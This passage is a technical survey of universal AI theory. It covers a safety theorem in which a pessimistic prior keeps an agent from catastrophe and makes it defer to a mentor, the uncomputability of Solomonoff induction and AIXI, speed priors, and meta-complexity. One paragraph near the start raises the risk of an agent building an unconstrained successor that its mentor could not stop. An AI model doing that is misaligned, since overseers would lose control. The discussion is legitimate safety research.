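Like asymptotic optimality, this count compares policies from wherever the agent currently stands, so it would not reflect a fall into a trap. A separate safety theorem covers traps. Let E be an event that a program can recognise, such as a particular catastrophic sequence of actions. The universal prior includes environments that behave normally until E first happens and then give −L forever, and no percept before E can rule them out. If these environments have a combined probability of one in a thousand when E happens, a penalty of L = 1,999 is enough to lower the agent's value to −1. The Bayes-optimal policy acts only while its value is above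 −1, so it will not take the action that completes E. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use the same kind of fear that kept the commuter on her bus under the dogmatic prior.

If the penalty L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the description length of the catastrophe E in bits and C is a constant, the Bayes-optimal policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description doubles the penalty needed for this guarantee. A larger penalty makes the agent call for help more often. The expected number of steps on which the agent calls a mentor because of low value is at most L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ), where w is the true environment's prior weight. For L = 1,999, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 277,000 steps.

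Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable and that it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. The handcuffs may also keep the agent from achieving things that none of its mentors can. The agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

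## How hard is exact updating to compute?

No computer can carry out the universal agent's belief update exactly, however long it runs. It can produce estimates that converge to the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Penalising slow programs makes the update computable but still slow, and whether a fast universal predictor exists depends on an open question in cryptography. Planning can also require a lot of computation, even when updating requires little.

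### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, a second program can run it, compare its probabilities for 0 and 1, and print the less probable bit, or 0 if they are equal. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

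The fatal sequence can be simple. After k ones in n bits, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next bit is a one at (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the second program prints 0. The probability of a one is now 1/3, so the program prints 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The sequence continues as 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. A predictor that also checks for alternating patterns could predict this sequence, but it has a different fatal sequence.

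The universal prior avoids this argument only because it is not computable. If it were, its fatal sequence would also be computable and have some positive prior weight w. The mixture's total log loss on that sequence would then be at most log₂(1/w), but loss on a fatal sequence grows by at least one bit per step. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) therefore reasonably describes incomputability as a requirement for bounded error rather than a defect.

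Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not computable either, whichever universal machine defines it. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could compute an environment that gives no reward while the agent follows that policy and a reward of 1 forever once it deviates. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI's estimate of its own value in this environment would sink towards zero, while the estimated value of deviating would never fall below the environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

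*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations to the universal prior do not always converge with each other. An approximation can still predict well on the data people encounter, but choosing between approximations requires a justification that the universal prior does not supply.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Logicians rank uncomputable questions in the *arithmetical hierarchy* by the searches needed to answer them. Whether a program ever stops is a question that requires one open-ended search. Running the program will eventually confirm that it stops if it does, but can't confirm that it never will. Whether a program goes on printing forever is a harder question, because it requires an open-ended search for every number n to check that the program prints an n-th symbol. Watching the program generally can't confirm either answer.

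A function is *limit computable* if some algorithm can produce a sequence of provisional answers that converges to the right one. The stopping question is limit computable because an algorithm can run the program and answer "no" until it stops, then "yes". This answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody knows whether it is final. Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable because an ordinary computer cannot converge to anything higher in the hierarchy.

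The universal prior meets this requirement. To estimate the probability of a sequence, a computer runs all programs, giving each a little time in turn, and adds 2^(−program length) whenever one prints the sequence. The total only rises, so it approaches the true value from below.

Prediction is harder because it divides one such total by another. Suppose the programs found so far give the past a total of 0.02 and the past followed by a 1 a total of 0.01, so the predicted chance of a 1 is 1/2. If the search then finds a slow program that reproduces the past but continues with a 0, adding 0.02 to the first total only, the prediction drops to 1/4. If it next finds a slow program that reproduces the past and continues with a 1, adding 0.02 to both totals, the prediction returns to 1/2. The prediction converges, but it can rise and fall along the way, so its current value is neither a lower nor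 an upper bound on the limit. Posterior weights behave the same way because their denominator is the mixture's probability for the past.

### Survival and ties

AIXI has to compute values as well as probabilities. Its original formula counts only programs that print all m percepts of the agent's life. For an endless life, Hutter let m grow without limit, so a reward counts only if the percepts never stop. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop, and another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. Under the original formula, the agent chooses the smaller reward. The formula also makes values harder to compute, because the agent has to know which programs print forever.

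Leike and Hutter instead use a *recursive* value function, which adds the current reward to the expected value of what follows. Every reward then counts when it arrives, so the agent takes the reward of 1. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a computer can approximate the total from below. After dividing by the probability of the past, the value is limit computable, as predictions are.

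The other obstacle is choosing between actions of equal value. If the estimates for two levers both converge to 0.5, the lead may switch between them forever, so that an algorithm that always picks the higher estimate never settles on one. A tie-breaking rule does not help, because the algorithm would first have to find out whether there is a tie.

Leike and Hutter show how hard this can be with a specially built environment. In simplified form, the right lever always gives a reward. With probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, …, the left lever gives the same reward only if a certain program eventually prints its i-th symbol, and otherwise the environment produces no further output. The levers are equally good exactly when the program prints forever. If an agent prefers the left lever in a tie, its choice therefore shows whether the program prints forever, which no limit-computable procedure can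 decide in general.

Accepting a small loss removes the difficulty. If the program stops after 20 symbols, the left lever is worse by only 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. An *ε-optimal* policy, whose value is always within ε of the best, can ignore such differences. For example, the algorithm can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, each switch is a real improvement, so the algorithm can switch only finitely many times. The margins must be small because the losses accumulate. At γ = 0.9, losing 0.001 in value at every step lowers the total value by at most 0.01.

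| Agent | Original value, exact | Original value, ε-optimal | Recursive value, exact | Recursive value, ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 2 |

Level 1 means computable, and level 2 means limit computable. Each further level requires a hypothetical device that can answer harder questions. The table gives upper bounds, and the first row assumes that the environment never stops producing percepts and that the discount scheme is computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, treated fixed and endless lifetimes separately. The later paper uses the recursive value throughout, which makes the distinction unnecessary.

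The 2017 abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper's theorems are narrower. With the original value function, they prove that even ε-optimal agents are not limit computable for certain universal mixtures. With the recursive value function, they prove that optimal policies are not limit computable in a specially built environment. For AIXI itself with the recursive value function, they prove only that it is not computable and needs at most level 3.

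The ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable but can still be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while another gives 1 forever if a certain program halts and eventually 0 if it doesn't. The two actions' values always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum must choose the better one, and computing its choice would solve the halting problem.

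BayesExp also has a limit-computable version, which replaces its exact policies with approximations whose errors shrink over time. For suitable discount schemes, this version is still weakly asymptotically optimal. An agent that explores enough to learn in every computable environment therefore need not be harder to compute than ε-optimal AIXI.

### AIXItl

A limit-computable agent can't determine when to stop computing and act. Hutter addressed this in 2000 with AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision.

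Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without a check on these estimates, AIXItl would always follow a program that always printed the highest possible number. It therefore first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only programs it can prove never overestimate their value in the universal mixture. Such proofs can exist even though the mixture is uncomputable, because a finite computation can establish a lower bound on it.

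Without calculating posterior weights, AIXItl does at least as well, measured under the mixture, as any program within the length limit l and time limit t whose soundness has a short enough proof. It searches for proofs only once, but each decision takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, and each program runs for a millionth of a second, running all of them in turn would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or about three million times the age of the universe.

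On the unlucky universal machine described earlier, no program has a proof of soundness, so all this computing time buys nothing.

### Speed priors

Another approach changes the prior. Solomonoff's prior assumes only that the source of the data is computable, which *The New AI* calls "apparently harmless". The prior ignores how long the computation takes. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which gives slow programs less weight. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that needs T steps to print the data has weight 2^(−ℓ)/T. Doubling the running time then halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does, and running for a million steps reduces the weight by as much as adding about 20 bits.

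This makes the prior computable. To find the probability of a sequence to within 0.001, a computer can stop every program after 1,000 steps, because programs that run longer have a combined weight below 0.001. Prediction needs much more precision because it requires dividing by the probability of the past bits. After 100 bits that look like coin tosses, that probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so the computer may have to run programs for about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

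The speed prior still predicts well if the source is fast. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. After a million bits, the prior's total log loss is at most 100 + 40 = 140 bits. The bound grows with the length of the sequence, unlike Solomonoff's, but only logarithmically.

Putnam's argument also shows that no algorithm can compute these predictions in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. If one could, the fatal sequence could also be computed in polynomial time, and the total loss on it would grow logarithmically. But the loss on that sequence is at least one bit per step. A 2016 analysis of speed priors by Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter includes this result and a doubly exponential upper bound on the computation time for their own variant.

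### Planning can be harder than updating

An agent with a short list of candidates can update quickly and still be unable to plan. Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of planning by how the required resources grow with the size of the problem. Leike and Hutter collect the main results for Markov models whose rules the agent already knows.

Planning in an MDP, where the agent sees the state, means finding the best policy, and it is *P-complete*. It is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which suggests that splitting the work among many processors would not speed it up dramatically.

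In a POMDP, the agent has to keep a probability for each hidden state. With n states, one update takes about n² multiplications, or 10,000 for a hundred states. Planning is much harder. Deciding whether any policy exceeds a given value over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

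The result holds even if actions only reveal information about the hidden state and never change it. A Bayesian agent with a finite list of candidate bandits faces this kind of problem, where the hidden state is which bandit is the true one. The hard part is choosing the first test when the best second test depends on the first one's outcome.

| Problem | One belief update | Planning |
|---|---|---|
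| Known MDP | None needed | P-complete |
| Known POMDP, limited horizon | About n² multiplications | PSPACE-complete |
| Known POMDP, endless horizon | About n² multiplications | Undecidable |
| All semicomputable environments | Limit computable | Limit computable if ε-optimal |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every POMDP. With discounting, an agent that accepts a small error can avoid this problem by searching the tree of possible futures only to a finite depth, though even that part of the tree may be far too large to search. Leike and Hutter prove that ε-optimal planning is computable in any known computable environment that always produces another percept, if the discount scheme is also computable.

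### Prediction and code-breaking

Universal prediction might still be fast if it considers only sources that are themselves fast. Whether this works depends on whether *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

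A classical theorem shows that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and the seed is 300 bits. A Bayesian predictor whose class includes every seed makes at most about 1,300 wrong guesses, however long the sequence, because it can in effect test all 2³⁰⁰ seeds. An efficient predictor gets about half of the first million bits wrong. The data contain enough information to predict the rest of the sequence, but extracting it efficiently would require breaking the generator.

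Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, proved the converse, that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can carry out a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prediction. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin had suggested this in 1990 without giving a full proof. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which many problems are hard on typical inputs but cryptography is impossible. Hirahara and Nanashima observe that machine learning would work very well in such a world.

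Their guarantee is for the average case: it covers typical sources that an efficient process might produce. The limiting factor is *computational depth*. Let qᵗ(x) be minus the logarithm of the probability that a universal machine prints x within t steps when its program is random. The depth of x is

cdᵗ(x) = qᵗ(x) − K(x)

or roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe x if the description must also be fast to run. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because its shortest description is long but fast. A long list of solutions to hard puzzles may be deep, since a short program can find them by brute force but only after a very long search.

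Fast processes rarely produce deep strings. The chance that a process running for t steps produces a string of depth above k is at most about t · 2^(−k). For a million steps and a depth of 40, this bound is about one in a million, up to a constant factor. The 2023 algorithm takes time exponential in the depth, so it is fast on typical sources but no better than brute force on the deepest ones.

### A predictor for every fast source

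Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, removed the restriction to typical sources by making a stronger assumption. They assume that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can take any x and t and, with high probability, return a number that is at least K(x) and at most Kᵗ(x) plus a term logarithmic in the length of x. Here Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Such an algorithm would exist if all problems in NP (those whose solutions are easy to check) were easy on average.

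The source is an unknown program of s bits that may toss coins and runs for at most t steps. At each round, it prints a symbol of n bits. The predictor succeeds in a round if its probability for every event concerning the next symbol is within ε of the true one, and it may fail in a fraction δ of rounds. Under the assumption, a single algorithm achieves this for every such source in time polynomial in t, given on the order of

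s · n² / (ε⁶ · δ⁵)

rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Another version needs only about s / (ε² · δ) rounds, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, and it has to know the number of rounds in advance.

Ignoring constants, for a 1,000-bit source that prints single bits, with ε and δ both 0.1, the first formula gives 10¹⁴ rounds and the second gives a million. A predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of s/ε² + s/δ rounds, here 110,000. The second version therefore uses data almost as efficiently as possible, so a fast predictor need not require much more data than one with unlimited time.

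The proof shows that the average depth is small when the sequence is divided into enough blocks. The algorithm divides the past into blocks and uses the earlier blocks as advice when it predicts within a later one. Under the assumption, the depths of the blocks, each measured given the earlier ones, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus a logarithmic term per block. The total depth is usually at most proportional to s, so with enough blocks the average is small and the earlier method runs quickly on most of them. The predictor may fail in the few deep blocks. To run in time polynomial in every parameter, the first version also merges neighbouring blocks on which the method already works and tries again.

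The assumption is probably false, because it would make every one-way function easy to reverse. If modern cryptography is secure, no efficient predictor can succeed on every fast source. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct, without any assumption, polynomial-time algorithms that predict a source's next bit to any fixed accuracy whenever some efficient algorithm can. They concede that these algorithms may be too slow to use, because simulating a universal machine adds a large constant factor. Trained neural predictors, which a later section covers, are much faster but have no such guarantee.

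Nobody has settled whether one-way functions exist. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (October 2026) wrote that researchers do not yet know which of Impagliazzo's five worlds is the real one. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve, would rule out one-way functions, but a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist.

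AI systems have recently solved several famous problems, but they have not settled P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow told readers not to expect them to do so soon. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) mentions an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. The refutation does not provide a polynomial-time method, and Fortnow expects the algorithm never to beat existing solvers.

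Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem covers predicting a source that runs on its own, whereas an agent has to plan its actions in an environment that responds to them. If P equalled NP, time-bounded universal prediction would be efficient, but nobody knows whether PSPACE-complete problems would become easy too. An agent might then be able to predict every fast source but have no efficient way to choose its next experiment.

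## Which assumptions reduce the universal agent to simpler problems?

Planning, sequence prediction, supervised learning, bandits, board games and optimisation are special cases of the universal agent's problem. Each results from an assumption that removes or shortens part of the agent's formula. But an assumption reduces computation only if it restricts the agent's model class. AIXI considers every program regardless of the environment it is in, so an easy environment does not make its calculations easier.

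With the mixture written as a single probability, the best action at step k after history h is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ)

Hutter works out what one decision costs if the mixture contains only programs of at most ℓ bits that run for at most t steps. With A actions, E percepts and n steps left, it takes on the order of

(A · E)ⁿ · 2^ℓ · t

operations. The first factor is the size of the planning tree, the second is the number of candidate programs, and the third is the time needed to run each one. With two actions, two percepts, ten steps left, 20-bit programs and t = 1,000, a decision takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Most simplifying assumptions shrink either the tree or the list of candidates.

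### A known environment

An agent that knows the true environment μ can use μ in place of ξ. It then has no candidates to weigh and only needs to plan, so the factor 2^ℓ disappears and the example shrinks to about 10⁹ operations.

If the known environment is also deterministic, the agent can predict every percept. Each sum then has a single term, and the agent can choose all its actions in advance. With two actions and ten steps, it compares only 1,024 action sequences. In a random environment, it would also have to plan a reaction to each possible percept.

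Even this simplest case can require too much computation to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, the agent knows the distances between some towns and must find the shortest round trip through all of them. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips. In theory, the agent names the shortest one immediately, because its formula contains an exhaustive search. Hutter calls this "solution" unacceptable in practice and considers the universal agent overkill for such problems.

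### Actions that do not affect the observations

Suppose instead that the environment is unknown but the agent's actions have no influence on what it observes. The forecaster with the umbrella is in this position, and she also knows how her reward depends on the weather. If r(a, o) is the reward for action a when the observation is o, the highest achievable value is

V*(h) = max(a) Σ(o) ξ(o | h) · r(a, o) + Σ(o) ξ(o | h) · V*(ho)

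The action a appears only in the first term. The second term, the value of the future, is the same whatever she does now, so she can choose the action with the highest expected reward at this step and ignore the rest of the tree. The number of steps left no longer matters, and the example needs about 4 × 10⁹ operations per decision.

In Hutter's version, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. If the sequence were made of 26 letters instead of bits, a wrong guess would rule out only one letter. The agent's guess would then affect what it learns, and the best guess for this step might not be the best in the long run.

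### Independent examples

Supervised learning adds another assumption to prediction. Each example is a pair, an input x and a label y, and all the pairs come independently from the same unknown distribution. The likelihood of a candidate is then a product with one factor per example:

w(ν | data) ∝ w(ν) · ν(y₁ | x₁) · … · ν(yₙ | xₙ)

The order of the factors doesn't matter, so the learner can treat its history as an unordered collection of examples. To label a new input, it still averages the candidates' predictions.

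Hutter argues that AIXI would discover how to learn from examples, although it was designed to learn from rewards. A teacher shows the agent pairs, such as an object and its name, sometimes leaves the name blank, and rewards a correct answer. If the correspondence between objects and names takes 1,000 bits to describe, an agent that never sees a completed pair has to extract those bits from rewards. Each yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least about 1,000 rewards, and usually far more, because nearly all its early answers are wrong.

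If the teacher shows completed pairs, the shortest programs that reproduce the observations should already contain the correspondence. The rewards then only have to teach the agent to fill in the blank, which takes a few bits. Hutter offers this argument as motivation, not as a proof. It depends on the shortest programs storing the correspondence in a form the agent can reuse.

### Candidates without randomness

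If every candidate environment is deterministic, updating only crosses out the candidates that were wrong, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

One of Hutter's examples of supervised learning has 18 objects, each small or big, red, green or blue, and square, triangular or circular. Suppose a learner must find out which objects belong to a group and considers eight rules, one for each of these properties. It is told that the small red square belongs, which leaves "small", "red" and "square". It is then told that the big red circle belongs, which leaves only "red" and so determines the labels of all 18 objects.

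The learner is this fast because it considers only a short list of rules. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules for dividing 18 objects into members and non-members. A learner that gave them all equal weight would learn nothing about an object from the labels of the others, because half of the rules consistent with those labels would include it.

Deterministic candidates also shrink the planning tree. For a fixed sequence of actions, each candidate predicts exactly one sequence of percepts, so N candidates allow at most N futures. With eight candidates, two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps, the tree has at most 8 · 2¹⁰ = 8,192 leaves, compared with up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, when the candidates are not deterministic.

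### One unchanging state

In a bandit where each pull either succeeds or fails, the agent can replace its history with each arm's counts of successes and failures. The maxima and sums still alternate because the choice of arm determines what the agent learns.

Planning is still hard even with the counts. If each of ten arms can be in 100 states of belief, there are 10²⁰ combinations. In 1979, John Gittins showed how to avoid considering them all, which Leike calls a breakthrough. The agent calculates one number for each arm separately, then always pulls the arm with the highest number.

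This number, the *Gittins index*, is the guaranteed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm first, with the freedom to switch to the guaranteed reward at any later time.

Take the unknown lever from earlier, which pays 1 on every pull with probability p and otherwise never pays. Let the guaranteed reward be λ. The agent tries the lever once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise takes λ from the next step on. This plan is worth p + (1 − p) · γ · λ, and setting it equal to λ gives

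λ = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.87, more than twice the expected reward of the next pull. The difference is the value of what the agent may learn. At p = 1/11, the index is exactly 0.5, which matches the earlier threshold for preferring this lever to a safe one that pays 0.5.

The agent now gets another unknown lever. With probability 0.7 it pays 0.8 on every pull, and otherwise it never pays. Its next pull has an expected reward of 0.56, but its index is about 0.77, which is lower than the 0.4 lever's. The Gittins rule therefore tries the 0.4 lever first, although that lever's next pull has a lower expected reward. Working backwards through the full tree for these two levers gives the same answer, with a value of about 0.702 for starting with the 0.4 lever and about 0.688 for starting with the other.

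The rule is exact only if the arms are independent, so that pulling one gives no information about another, and each arm stays the same while nobody pulls it. The first condition fails in the earlier example with environments A, B and C, where a success on the left arm lowered the predicted chance of success on the right. A calculation for a single arm could not have taken this into account.

The discounting must also be geometric. Under geometric discounting, an arm that isn't pulled is worth as much tomorrow as today, because the relative weights on future rewards are the same at every step. An agent with a fixed lifetime has less time left at each step to use what it learns, so an arm becomes less valuable even when it isn't pulled.

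### Independent episodes

Many tasks come in rounds, such as a series of chess games. If the rounds are independent, the probability of a whole history is a product with one factor per round. Hutter shows that the best action in a known environment of this kind depends only on the current round, so the agent needs to look ahead only to the end of that round.

With two actions and two percepts, a tree for 1,000 steps has about 10⁶⁰² leaves. If the steps form 100 independent rounds of ten, the agent needs 100 trees with about a million leaves each.

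Rounds also make the choice of horizon harmless, though in general it can do harm. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000. The working period grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an agent with an infinite horizon never takes a holiday.

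The tree splits into separate rounds only if the agent already knows the environment. Even if the rounds are independent in every environment, they are not independent in the mixture, because what happens in one round changes the weights for the next. For example, if each pull of the safe or the unknown lever were a separate round, an agent that planned each round separately would miss the benefit of exploring.

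### A perfect opponent

In a game such as chess, the other player is part of the environment. If this player always makes the best reply, each sum over percepts has only one term, and the agent's formula becomes

max min max min … (final result)

Hutter proves that an agent that knows it faces such an opponent plays the minimax strategy. The agent still has to search the tree to find the best replies, but it can skip large parts of it. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore the other replies to that move. With six turns and 30 possible moves at each, there are 729 million lines of play, but a program that examines the moves in the best possible order needs to check only about 54,000. An agent that averages over replies generally cannot dismiss a move so early.

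The assumption can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, worth 0, while another loses (−1) if the opponent finds the right reply and wins (+1) otherwise. Minimax chooses the draw, but against an opponent who misses the reply 60 per cent of the time, the risky move has an expected result of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Hutter points out that an agent with a universal mixture could learn about such weaknesses and exploit them.

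Hutter also sketches how AIXI might learn chess from game results alone. At first it loses every game, often by making illegal moves, which it learns to avoid first. Next it learns which positions lose and tries to delay defeat. Eventually it wins a game by luck or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good, after which it can work out the rest. The sketch contains no theorem and no estimate of how many games this would take. Hutter considers game playing nearly as complex as general AI.

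One result per game is very little feedback. Hutter suggests that a teacher could judge every move and call about half of them good. Each judgment gives one bit of information if good and bad are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if one move in a hundred is good.

### An unknown function

In optimisation, the agent chooses an input, the environment returns the value of a fixed function, and the agent tries to get low values. Hutter's examples include the cost of a car design, the electrical resistance of a material and how much a particular person dislikes a painting. Nobody can calculate the last one, so the agent has to show the person paintings to learn its values.

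Because the function is fixed, repeating an input reveals nothing new. But the agent's choices determine what it learns, and it needs to look more than one step ahead. In an example from Hutter, two inputs each have a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The second has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimizes only the next expected value repeats the first input forever.

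With n trials left, repeating the first input gives a total of 2n. Trying the second input once and then repeating the better of the two gives an expected total of (7n + 3)/4. The second plan is better when n is greater than 3.

The result depends on what the agent is meant to minimise. Hutter distinguishes the sum of all the values, the value of the final answer and the lowest value found on the way. If only the final answer counted, the agent could explore without penalty until its last trial. For the sum, he proves that an agent with a universal prior over functions tries every input if there are finitely many and its horizon is long enough. He has no theorem about how quickly its guesses improve.

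There is a limit to how quickly acting agents can improve. If only one of a lock's 2²⁰ combinations opens it, each wrong attempt eliminates a single combination, so any method may need about a million attempts. A predictor shown a 20-bit sequence one bit at a time would make at most 20 mistakes. Both the combination and the sequence take about 20 bits to describe, but a wrong attempt at the lock provides almost none of that information. An acting agent's mistakes therefore have no bound proportional to the length of the environment's description, unlike a predictor's.

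| Assumption | What drops out of the formula | What remains to compute | Cost if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the environment | The mixture | Expectimax in one environment | The agent never corrects its model |
| Actions do not affect observations | Everything after the next step | The best single choice | The agent ignores the consequences of its actions |
| Independent examples from one distribution | The order of the history | One product per candidate, then a single choice | The learner misses trends |
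| Deterministic candidates | Probabilities other than 0 and 1 | Which candidates still fit | One misread percept can eliminate the truth |
| One state, independent arms, geometric discounting | Planning for all arms together | One index per arm | The agent misses delayed effects and links between arms |
| Independent rounds in a known environment | Steps after the current round | One short tree per round | The agent ignores what carries over |
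| A perfect opponent | Averaging over replies | Minimax | The agent does not exploit mistakes |
| A fixed unknown function | Any effect of earlier trials on a value | Which input to try next | The agent trusts old values that have changed |

### A restricted agent or a simple environment

Hutter describes two ways to study a universal agent in a setting such as a bandit problem. A researcher can build a Bayesian agent whose model class contains only bandits, or run AIXI on the bandit problem. The first approach requires a different agent for each class of problems, while the second uses the same agent for all of them.

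Restricting the agent's candidate environments to bandits simplifies the computation, but placing AIXI in a bandit environment does not. A bandit agent can store just the number of wins and losses for each arm, because the order of past pulls doesn't matter in any of its candidate environments. AIXI also considers environments in which the left arm gives reward only on prime-numbered steps, or stops giving reward a year after the first pull of the right arm. It has to keep the full history to test such candidates, and infinitely many of them fit any finite history.

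The difference matters even in prediction. Hutter noted in 2000 that AIXI does not make exactly the same guesses as Solomonoff's predictor, although he argued that it suits the task equally well. Solomonoff's predictor assumes that if 1 is the wrong guess, then 0 is the right one. AIXI has to learn this connection, because its mixture also includes programs that reward the two guesses by unrelated rules.

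Hutter's proof for an agent that looks one step ahead shows only that each mistake eliminates at least one program. For a sequence with a 20-bit description, this limits the number of mistakes to about a million, up to a constant factor, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's predictor is about 20. Hutter suspected the true number was much closer to 20 but admitted that his arguments for this were weak.

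An agent that considers only fixed functions assumes from the start that the same input always gives the same value. AIXI would have to learn this from experience, but the rule takes only a few bits to describe, so Hutter expects AIXI to do only slightly worse at optimisation.

Leike and Hutter show that such optimism is justified only under a condition on the universal machine. Without one, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in a bandit or an ergodic MDP, because the dogmatic prior can keep it on one arm or in any loop of states that yields some reward. This holds even when the true environment is simple, because AIXI's class still contains the punishing environments.

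They mention an exception for prediction, where AIXI does succeed if it looks only one step ahead, because a threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choice. Suppose the dogma demands a guess that AIXI has learned is wrong. Obeying brings almost no reward at this step, so AIXI has nothing to lose by disobeying, and its first correct guess shows that the threat was false. If it looked further ahead, the rewards it expected from later correct guesses could keep it obedient.

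By contrast, the self-optimizing theorem guarantees that a Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the optimum, whatever positive weights it starts with, if it considers only ergodic MDPs and its horizon keeps growing. Assuming ergodicity excludes environments that punish the agent forever, because they have a state with no way out.

A class of bandits also excludes permanent punishment, since earlier actions do not affect an arm's chance of giving a reward. But under geometric discounting, a bandit agent may still never try the better arm.

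Restricting the class of environments does not always make the agent computable. Solomonoff's predictor considers only sequences that its guesses cannot influence, yet it is still uncomputable. The universal prior over functions is also uncomputable, and Hutter adds that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function. Agents that run on real computers need much smaller classes, such as MDPs with unknown probabilities or context trees, which predict from the last few symbols of the history.

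## How do Markov assumptions keep the posterior manageable?

If the agent can observe the state and the number of states is finite, its beliefs fit into a table of counts, and Bayes' rule adds one to a single entry at each step. The table stays the same size however long the agent runs. Planning remains hard because the agent has to consider every table it might hold later, so practical methods sample a few possible futures or follow simpler rules for exploring. These methods also need someone to define the states, and Marcus Hutter has studied how an agent could do that itself.

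### Learning by counting

RiverSwim, a standard test problem, has six positions along a river. Swimming left, with the current, always works, but swimming right often fails. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and sees its position, but doesn't know how often each move succeeds.

At one position, a stroke to the right moves the agent forward with unknown probability p. If the agent considers all values of p equally plausible, its prior density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A success multiplies the density by p, which gives 2p after rescaling. A second success gives 3p². A failure then multiplies the density by 1 − p, which gives 12p²(1 − p) after rescaling. The mean of this density is 3/5, which is the probability the agent assigns to success on the next stroke.

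Laplace's rule gives the same answer by counting. The agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds one to the matching count for each real result. Two successes and one failure bring the counts to 3 and 2, and 3/(3 + 2) is 3/5. The densities are *Beta distributions*, proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) for counts a and b.

With more than two outcomes, the *Dirichlet distribution* takes its place. For counts φ₁, …, φₘ, the density is proportional to

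p₁^(φ₁−1) · p₂^(φ₂−1) · … · pₘ^(φₘ−1)

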